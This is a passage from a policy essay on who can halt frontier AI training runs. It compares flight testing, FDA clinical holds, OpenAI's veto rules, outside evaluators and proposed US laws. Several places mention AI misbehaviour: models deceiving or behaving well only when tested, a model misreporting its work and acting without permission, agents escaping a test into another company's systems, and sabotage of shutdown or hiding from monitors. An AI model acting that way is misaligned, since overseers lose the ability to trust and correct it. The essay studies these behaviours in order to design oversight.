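*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* illustrates the point with the Titan, a carbon-fibre submarine that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted sensors to monitor the hull. In 2018 the company's director of marine operations warned that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds, and refused to authorise crewed tests until someone had scanned it for flaws. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang as the Titan came up, and the sensors recorded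 a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company did not treat this as an emergency. After a few more dives, the hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

Yudkowsky and Soares blame the loss of the Titan on the lack of a theory that OceanGate could have used to identify dangerous readings. Flutter engineers have such a theory for damping. But a strict go/no-go rule could have saved the Titan's passengers without one. If the company had agreed beforehand to stop diving after any permanent change it couldn't explain, the sensors would have been good enough. This gives some support to rules that put the burden of proof on the developer. Applied to AI, such a rule might stop training very often, because developers can't explain much of what their models do, but Yudkowsky and Soares would have little objection to that.

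Yudkowsky and Soares would accept the power to stop training, but not a procedure that normally ends with permission to continue. Yudkowsky thinks a good engineer's most basic skill is recognising projects that are beyond anyone's present ability. If someone asked an aerospace engineer to use NASA's methods to build a contagious virus that stops ageing, the engineer would refuse to start. Yudkowsky thinks people should refuse to build superintelligence for the same reason.

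### What weaker systems can teach

Comments under Yudkowsky's essay quote several alignment researchers' replies to earlier versions of the argument. Paul Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to find and fix the problem. Joe Carlsmith adds that developers might catch AI systems trying to take over, and learn from those attempts.

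Carlsmith also questions whether the fatal test has to happen. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, he proposes trying to ensure that no single AI system is ever in a position to kill everyone and take over. He thinks avoiding every such situation would be harder while companies use superhuman AI agents throughout the economy. His proposal would make some otherwise fatal failures survivable, as a flight-test team does by flying high enough for the pilot to recover from a spin.

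Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems can teach people something, but he doubts that they can teach enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any new design for keeping a powerful AI safe has a 10% chance of working. A team that survives its failures and can try 20 designs has a

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

chance of finding one that works, even if it learns nothing along the way. A team with one attempt has a 10% chance. If experiments on weaker systems raise that to 60%, they have been extremely valuable, and the team still fails four times in ten.

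The disagreement is about how well lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Yudkowsky argues by analogy that lending someone ten dollars won't show whether they would be honest with a billion. The borrower can work out when stealing is worthwhile, and a model might similarly behave well while it is too weak to win, or when it recognises a test. This is a good reason to distrust a reassuring result, but it doesn't show how much safety research on weaker models improves the odds, and one critic pointed out that nothing else in the essay does either. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes a similar middle position, accepting that an AI takeover is plausible but finding no good support for Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98% likely.

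Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that researchers who study a model's internals will probably learn how to improve its design before they learn whether its goals are wrong. He also argues that AI systems will be able to help make AI more capable long before they can help align it. If he is right, developers who spend a pause studying their model could bring the dangerous step closer.

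Another reader took the no-retry argument as a reason to pause at about human-level AI, where a mistake might produce a competent computer virus or a new criminal organisation but would not kill everyone. The pause would restore a stage at which losses are limited, but governments would have to agree on it and judge correctly where the boundary lies.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly deny two of the five conditions for a protective halt: that there will be a precursor people can read in time, and that the loss from a bad step is bounded. Their argument is strongest against a regulator that approves each step because the last one went well. It is weaker against halts that come well before anyone expects a model to be able to overpower people, since failures at that stage are survivable and the remaining question is how much people can learn from them.

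### What waiting costs

The opposite complaint is that halts do harm. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) responds to Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, who said the administration was considering a rule requiring developers to prove advanced models safe before release, as drugmakers must. Its example is beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and other heart conditions. The FDA first approved one of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years more to approve its main uses. The essay attributes thousands of deaths a year to delays in approving these drugs, and tens of thousands per decade to FDA delays in general, but gives no calculation for either figure.

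Fear of blame is a plausible reason for delays in drug approval. The public blames the FDA when it approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, but hardly anyone knows which patients died because a good drug was still waiting for approval. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore wait too long. The same incentive would apply to an official deciding whether to let a training run continue.

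Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated the benefit and harm of faster drug review. They studied the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, which from 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees to fund faster reviews. They valued the earlier access to drugs at the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They based their estimate of the harm on drugs that companies submitted in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons, and put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years of life. Their lowest estimate of the benefit is about two and a half times their highest estimate of the harm.

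This is good evidence that slow review can do more harm than good. But the FDA got faster partly by paying for more reviewers. The study also converts economic gains into years of life, so its figures aren't a count of patients saved. And because every drug in it still needed approval, the study compares a slower FDA with a faster one and can't show what harm the approval requirement itself prevents. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

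*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that AI would suffer even more from delay, because a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and an AI model is often out of date within 10 to 15 months. The comparison is misleading because the drug figure runs from discovery to registration and includes years of laboratory work and clinical trials. The FDA's initial review before a phase I trial takes 30 days.

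The essay is also about release. Delaying a release withholds a finished model that people could be using to read medical scans or find security flaws. Halting a training run for three months leaves the existing models in use, so the public loses only three months of the next model's improvements over them. That loss could still be large if the next model is much better at medical research, but it differs from the loss in the beta-blocker story.

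Finally, it warns that approval favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a delay, over start-ups, universities and open-source developers. This is a strong objection to licensing every AI model, but a weaker one to a rule that covers only the largest training runs. Start-ups and universities rarely do runs of that size, although falling costs would let more of them cross a fixed threshold.

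### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more to the stage at which the gate would apply. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. It distinguishes better AI methods from the products that use them and from people's adoption of those products. Electric power did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they think both its benefits and its risks come mainly from deployment. On this view, a halt during training interrupts the stage that contributes least to either.

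Narayanan and Kapoor give misuse as one example. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, because the harm depends on what the user does with the email. Testing the model more thoroughly at a checkpoint won't reveal the user's plans. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on email filters, safer browsers and trained staff, which also work against criminals who don't use AI.

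They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developer's intentions on a huge scale, by far the most speculative of the risks. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They argue that a badly designed system will fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory.

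Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is close to envelope expansion. They favour small steps and watching for early signs of danger, but they expect the steps to happen as organisations adopt AI, with many separate buyers and regulators making the go/no-go decisions. They even approve of some compulsory halts, such as the automatic trading curbs that followed the stock-market crash of May 2010, and they credit the threat of losing a licence with keeping self-driving car companies in check.

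Narayanan and Kapoor's account is weakest where harm could come before adoption, as with the theft and secret use that worry Salvador. No customer tries out a stolen or secret model in a minor job first. They also treat a model that hides its intentions as an engineering problem, which developers can solve partly with AI. If such a model behaved well in minor jobs because it was waiting for a major one, the paperclip argument would fail for the same reason as the ten-dollar loan.

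In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor classify licences to build powerful AI as "nonproliferation", an attempt to limit who can have the technology. They expect such limits to fail because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. If the limits did succeed, they think society would become more fragile, because many products would depend on a few companies' models and one flaw could affect them all. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from failures. Their proposals include early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for software. They also favour open release of models, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course.

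### What a gate gives in return

Supporters of approval can reply that a gate produces trust and evidence as well as delay. Buyers can't easily judge whether a complicated product is safe, so they may use it more readily after someone independent has checked it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call the choice between regulation and adoption a false one, give some of the best examples. A 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid helped people trust online transactions, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly after the FAA set clear rules for small drones in 2016.

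These rules governed what people did with a technology, though, and none stopped anyone from developing it, so they support a check before release better than a halt during training. The reply about evidence transfers more easily, because Carpenter and Ezell's point that a demanding regulator makes companies test more also applies to a gate between training steps. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more evidence, but through transparency rules and research funding, which don't require anyone to wait.

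A simple inequality helps to locate the disagreement. Let L be the number of lives lost for each month of delay, m the length of the halt in months, H the number of deaths in the accident that the halt is meant to prevent, and p the chance that the halt prevents it. The halt saves more lives than it costs if

p × H > m × L.

Suppose a three-month halt leads to 1,000 deaths a month, or 3,000 in total. If the accident would kill 10,000 people, the halt needs more than a 30% chance of preventing it to save lives on average. If the accident would kill all eight billion people alive, a chance of about one in 2.7 million is enough.

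Yudkowsky and Soares think that H is everyone, but that p is low for a halt between steps, because the warning won't come or nobody will understand it. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* emphasises L. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the calculation. Like Carpenter and Ezell, they doubt that anyone can put a reliable probability on such harm, so they regard any value of p as a personal guess. They also argue that a government should restrict its citizens' freedom only for reasons they can reasonably be expected to accept. They can oppose a training gate without denying any of the five conditions, because they doubt that the hazard is real enough, or arises early enough, to justify one.

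## Who can order a halt

The first condition for a protective halt is that someone has the power to order one. Insiders order most of the halts in flight tests and phase I trials. The FDA can make a company stop a drug trial, but its role is mainly to keep a trial from starting or to suspend it later, and military flight testing mostly does without an external hold. No regulator has a power comparable to the FDA's over the training of an AI model. This is a real difference, and it makes AI seem to fail the condition, but it matters less than it would if regulators ordered most halts in the other two fields.

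An AI company could therefore come close to the Air Force's arrangement without a regulator, if it had independent reviewers and a senior official who acted on their advice. To match a phase I trial, it would also need an outside body that could refuse to let a training run begin or suspend one under way.

### Vetoes inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, sets out rules for the part insiders play in ordering a halt. It argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power.

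*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the approval procedure. The safety case explains how the company will contain the model, monitor it and avoid teaching it bad behaviour during the run. A colleague then looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. Finally, the case goes to senior leaders, any one of whom can veto the run, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

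On paper, this is stricter than the Air Force's procedure, in which a single official can accept the risk against a board's advice. How much the extra vetoes add depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw in a safety case. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one of them spots it is

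1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

If all three rely on the same briefing and miss the same things, the chance stays at 50%. The written dissent should help, since it gives the reviewers an account of the risk that the training team didn't write.

Under the rules, the affected run also pauses automatically, without an executive's order, if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. This goes further than the practice that Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described in August. OpenAI then aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggested a breach of a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was false, and managers expected them to pause the activity if they couldn't. A dangerous run could continue for about an hour even if everyone did their job,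 and for longer if nobody answered. An automatic pause limits the delay when nobody answers, but someone still has to stop the run if an acknowledged alert turns out to be right.

A halt may also have to cover more than the training run itself, because developers use models to generate training data and to grade other models' work. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, OpenAI wants companies to be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model and remove their effects. These records would partly answer Carpenter and Ezell's worry that an AI model is hard to define as a regulated product, since a company could at least work out which other models a misaligned one had influenced.

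OpenAI is still putting the rules into practice and expects to change them. They apply only to reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they don't cover a model's use inside the company or its release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a separate process of safety reviews, which a model has to pass before employees can use it for practical work and again before outsiders can. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, may oversee these decisions. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The September rules let the committee see the safety cases for training runs but give vetoes only to executives.

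OpenAI has paused its own training several times in 2026, and in September it cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, covers the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Mowshowitz welcomes the September rules but would also give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff, so that no single level of management holds every veto.

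His suggestion points to the main weakness, which is that a vice-president for research has a career and a reputation at stake in the run. At Edwards Air Force Base, that stake would disqualify someone from serving as an independent reviewer. The same rules make the senior leaders in charge of a run responsible for its safety case, so a leader who wants the run to go ahead may also have the power to veto it. OpenAI tries to align their interests by including the safety case and the response to any incident in their performance reviews. This could make them more careful, but they would still have a stake in the run.

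Lower-ranking employees are more exposed to dismissal. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says that they broke its rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part in the decision, while the researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Whichever account is right, OpenAI had the power to dismiss them, and a drug company has no such power over the FDA official who reviews its trial.

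### Outside assessors without a veto

Some of the missing independence could come from embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its models and records. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, and Mowshowitz sets out the terms in the newsletter thezvi.

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models could secretly work against the company, and publish two reports.
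- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, using checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These terms cover access and publication, and thezvi mentions no power to stop a run. A flight-test safety board has no such power over flights either, since it can only recommend. An evaluator who found something alarming at a checkpoint could tell the head of safety, who could veto the run. But a safety board reviews every plan before the flight, while the evaluators study subjects agreed with OpenAI, and Apollo has several months to report. If nobody has to wait for their findings, a run could be over before its reviewers read them.

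The terms also restrict what the evaluators can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders have the fewest other ways to learn about.

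Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz argues that these short pilots give much less access than that, since the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and can talk only to some of its staff. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That would be their most useful check if only OpenAI executives can halt a run. Even so, he prefers these assessments to none and thinks the company chose credible organisations.

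OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The National Law Review describes four layers of control in the accord. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks whether the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems.

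The accord resembles flight testing in separating reviewers from the people who run the programme, but it doesn't specify who must stop what. It is voluntary, with no penalties and no supervising agency. It doesn't define an independent auditor, require companies to publish the audits, or state what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. If a committee read an alarming report and let the run continue while the company worked on a fix, it would arguably still comply with the accord.

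### What governments can already do

The US government's most direct arrangement for new models is also voluntary. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federation of American Scientists examines in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The order directs national security agencies to build classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If a model crosses a classified threshold, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release it to selected partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

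The executive order's review period is similar in length to the FDA's 30-day review before a phase I trial, but the FDA can follow its review with a clinical hold. The order lets officials examine a model once training is over, but gives them no comparable power to refuse its release.

The European Union has more legal force. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

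These powers mainly cover models on the market. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before that stage, so an order to stop a model's first training run would have a weak legal basis. The Commission can still learn about such a run before it ends, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of realising that a model will cross the computation threshold for "systemic risk".

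Company policies also focus on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, covers the company's released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight.

### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models it had already released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government used its export powers to bar all foreign nationals from using the models, whether in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure it complied, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that day.

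The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. It later said the report behind the order came from researchers at Amazon, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). In its first statement, Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of new frontier models. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but the letter gave outsiders no technical case to weigh against its account.

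The Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, relaxed them in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected government organisations again. *Fable's return and fallout* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited progress in weeks of negotiations and the company's commitment to work on standards for assessing the security of AI models. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also mentions security commitments and reports that access began to return on 1 July.

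This was an external hold, because a body outside the company ordered it and the company obeyed within hours. It shows that outsiders can halt at least some of what an AI company does. The hold was as fast as a clinical hold, but a drug sponsor gets a written explanation and a deadline for the FDA's answer. Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the hold without knowing exactly what it had to fix.

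Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order did not meet that standard.

The suspension is weaker evidence about training, because export controls govern who may have access to a technology. Barring foreign employees from a half-trained model could slow a company down badly, but the company could in principle continue with American staff. The government can also get what it wants without issuing an order. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that OpenAI received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

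As of December 2026, the powers to halt look like this:

| Who | Training | Internal use | Release | Trigger | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's senior reviewers | Each can veto an RL run | Outside the September rules | Outside the September rules | An unconvincing safety case | Company rules, not yet fully in place |
| OpenAI's monitoring system | Pauses the affected RL run | Outside the September rules | Outside the September rules | A priority alert that nobody acknowledges in time | Company rules, not yet fully in place |
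| OpenAI's stage reviews and board committee | Oversight | Can keep a model in research | Can keep a model inside the company | A failed safety review | Company policy |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | No announced power | No announced power | No announced power | None | Private agreements |
| Auditors and board committees under the White House accord | No stated power | No stated power | No stated power | None stated | Voluntary |
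| US agencies under the June executive order | None | None | Early access for up to 30 days | A classified threshold for cyber capability | Voluntary |
| US Commerce Department, through export controls | Only indirect | Can bar foreign employees | Can bar foreign users, which ended all customer access in June | National security | Binding |
| European Commission | Doubtful | Doubtful | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A breach of duties or a serious systemic risk | Binding, with fines |

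According to the table's first column, only OpenAI's own executives and software have explicit power to stop a training run, and no law requires the company to preserve that power.

### Proposals for an emergency order

Several proposals would fill part of that gap. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, goes furthest towards covering training. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

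The FRONTIER Act would allow the government to stop a training run, but only in an emergency. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could also issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. Press accounts describe the bill more narrowly. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* mentions independent audits and transparency reports, while The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes a power to halt the deployment of dangerous models.

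The bill would also create a system of licensed outside verifiers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, verifiers would certify that large developers follow their chosen safety framework, but would judge whether the safety practices are good enough only at the very largest companies. With the verifiers, the Secretary could have information as well as a legal power. But the government would need its own staff to use that information, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for doing little to provide them.

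The AI Kill Switch Act (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House, would require AI companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal, so the shutdown would continue by default, as a clinical hold does.

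The bill's definitions could miss a model that a company is still training or testing, although the bill's name suggests that it covers any dangerous model.

The bill applies to a "covered technology", an AI system whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must also be a "covered entity", which means it operates such a technology, makes it available to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If a company trained its first big model from March to September 2027, released it in October and sold $2 billion of access by the end of the year, it would become a covered entity on 1 January 2028. The Secretary would have had no power over the model during its training or its first three months on sale.

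For an established company, the result depends on how a court reads the definition. If the $500 million has to come from the model in question, the bill doesn't cover a new model until the January after it has earned that much. If a company that qualifies through an older model is covered for all its expensive models, the bill could apply to one it hasn't released. The second reading seems more sensible, but the text doesn't settle which is correct.

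Even on the second reading, the bill requires a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. Other kinds need no injury, such as when a model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down or hides its actions from a monitor. These would be useful precursors, but the bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and developers are most likely to catch a model doing such things in structured tests.

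The exception makes some sense, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and a company might test less if each success could bring a shutdown order. But if a model breaks out of a test and into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face's in July 2026, the government could argue that the incident stopped being part of the test when it reached a real victim, while the developer could argue that the whole episode was part of the test. The bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment, which supports the government's argument, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". The same behaviour during an ordinary RL run might count as an incident without dispute.

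The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of the law's enactment, and every year after that. These updates could extend the law to companies that haven't sold anything. But the provision doesn't apply to the definition of a covered incident, so the exception for testing would remain unless Congress changed it.

It is also unclear how much of training an order could stop. The bill names powers to stop a system's inference (running the model to produce output), cut off users' access to it, and shut it down. An order to stop inference would in practice stop an RL run, because the model has to attempt tasks before the software can score them. It wouldn't necessarily stop the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text. But the Secretary's powers are not limited to the ones named, so the government could claim a power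 over that stage too.

Anthropic has drafted a third proposal, described by The News International, that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model. The model would have to pose an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or escape from its developer's control. Evaluators on a government register would have to report any such threat to the department within 72 hours of finding it. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

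The draft bars every other department, agency and official from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. This looks like an attempt to prevent a repeat of what happened in June. An independent judge would have to hear evidence before a halt, which addresses Anthropic's complaint about the export controls, but the government could no longer act on its own in an emergency. The draft also comes from one of the companies it would regulate. Its $1 billion threshold is ten times the one in the Kill Switch Act, although the draft would allow a halt before the damage happened.

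A court might also be able to order a halt. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had safeguards approved by a third party. Mowshowitz is unsure whether the case has merit, and notes that some commentators expect problems under the First Amendment. An order granting the request would impose an external hold on development without a new statute, but it would bind only one company.

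Compared with a clinical hold, the three proposals look like this:

| Power | Who gives the order | What the order can stop | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clinical hold on a phase I trial | Head of an FDA division | The start of a trial, or one under way | One of five listed grounds, including too little information to judge the risk |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Development, internal use and deployment | An imminent catastrophic risk |
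| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Inference, access and the system's operation, with training unclear | A covered incident has occurred |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release and use, and possibly development | An imminent threat above the casualty or damage threshold |

### Independence, information and legal force

An effective hold requires someone who is independent enough to say no, knows enough to say it at the right time, and can make the company obey. At present, these qualities are split among different people. OpenAI's executives know most about a run and can stop it, but they have a stake in its success. The embedded evaluators are more independent and will know a fair amount, but they can't stop a run. The Commerce Department has legal force and doesn't depend on Anthropic's profits, but in June it acted on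 a disputed report and couldn't, or wouldn't, explain what was wrong.

Independence is probably the easiest of these to improve. In the Federation of American Scientists' proposals, Mingyan Liu suggests letting federally funded research centres check the classified tests under the June order. These centres already do secure government work and don't rely on AI developers for money. The agencies would keep the final decision. Anthropic's draft addresses the same problem by banning payment by results.

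Stop authority over training runs most obviously lacks legal force, which the FRONTIER Act would largely supply. But the power would be hard to use early. All three proposals require the government to identify a danger or an incident before it can act, and during training the developer holds most of the evidence. An official who suspects a run is dangerous because the company's tests are poor would have no clear grounds for stopping it.

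The FDA can hold a phase I trial on that ground. A law that put the burden of proof on the developer could give a regulator the same power over a frontier training run, though the regulator would need experts who could tell a sound safety case from a poor one. Such a law could also let the regulator stop a run from starting, which none of the three emergency proposals is designed to do.

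## Whether AI scaling has steps at which to halt

Anyone with the power to halt a training run needs a sensible moment to use it. Doctors choose a dose before a volunteer takes it, and a test pilot knows the next airspeed before opening the throttle. AI developers also make choices in advance, such as the number of chips, the length of the run and the training data. These choices determine how much computation goes into the model, but developers find out what the model can do only afterwards.

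The same is partly true of drugs. Doctors choose the dose, but not how much reaches the blood or what it does there, so they have to measure both. Dose, like airspeed, varies continuously, and dose levels are conventions that investigators adopt because they need places to stop and examine the results. So a model's gradual change during training doesn't rule out steps, but someone has to choose their size beforehand, and the risk has to stay roughly constant while people study the results.

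### What can keep rising during a halt

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has no natural breaks because the training software adjusts the model after every small batch of data. Reinforcement learning doesn't even have a natural end, because the developer can keep adding tasks. But the developer can stop either kind of run at almost any point and save a checkpoint, which will be unchanged a month later. In this respect, training is easier to pause than a Phase I drug trial, where a volunteer's body keeps processing the drug after dosing stops.

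A model's abilities are harder to keep constant, because people can learn to get more out of the same checkpoint. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains" and describe three kinds that already exist. (This Altman is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, not OpenAI's chief executive.)

- Inference gain comes from giving a model more computation while it works on a task, for example by letting it reason for longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.
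- Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts or teams of cooperating copies. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw.
- Asset gain comes from giving a model something its developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified list of software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining computation.

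Improvements to the system around a model often cost little compared with pretraining, and anyone can copy a good design once it is published. A company that stopped training for three months could therefore end the halt with the same checkpoint but much more capable agents.

A well-written order could deal with some of this. While a model is in training, the developer normally controls how much computation its agents get and which tools they can use, so the developer could treat a tenfold increase in an agent's computing budget as a step and review it like any other. After release, many customers try their own agent designs, and the developer can't anticipate them all. Non-model gains are therefore a stronger objection to relying on one set of tests before release than to halting during training.

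Goemans and colleagues observe that basic tools help less as models improve, but that complicated systems can benefit more from a better model. A halt in training therefore also limits the later gains from those systems. Goemans and colleagues want governments and companies to keep checking models and to add other kinds of oversight, such as monitoring cloud computing and the systems people build around models.

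Continual learning would be harder to oversee through staged reviews, because a model that kept adjusting itself as people used it could drift into unsafe behaviour after passing its last review. Most current models stop learning when training ends, partly because models that learn continually still often forget old skills as they pick up new ones.

### Reviews set by effective compute

Developers can impose steps on training by agreeing to test a model whenever some quantity reaches a set value. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI both chose effective compute as that quantity. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of a run, and also every three months, to catch gains from further tuning and better tools. OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled.

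Suppose a company's best model took 1 unit of effective compute and its next will take 20. A fourfold rule requires reviews at 4 and 16 units. If the new run lasts 100 days at a steady rate, it passes the old model's total on day 5 and reaches the reviews on days 20 and 80. The company knows these dates before it starts, much as a test team knows its list of airspeeds.

Counting the computation is easy, but the gain from better algorithms is much harder to measure. Someone has to estimate how much computation older methods would have needed for the same result, and the answer depends on which result they choose. If training computation grows by a factor g each year and algorithms improve by a factor a, effective compute grows by g × a. The number of months between fourfold increases is then

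12 × ln 4 / ln(g × a).

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grows four to five times a year. The eight-month halving time behind Salvador's cost forecast implies an algorithmic gain of about 3 times a year. Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, estimated that gain at 16 to 60 times a year in a rough analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. Only the middle row of the table uses a number of my own, 6, which I assumed as a value between those estimates. The table sets g at 5 throughout.

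| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Months between fourfold increases | Months between doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15x | 6.1 | 3.1 |
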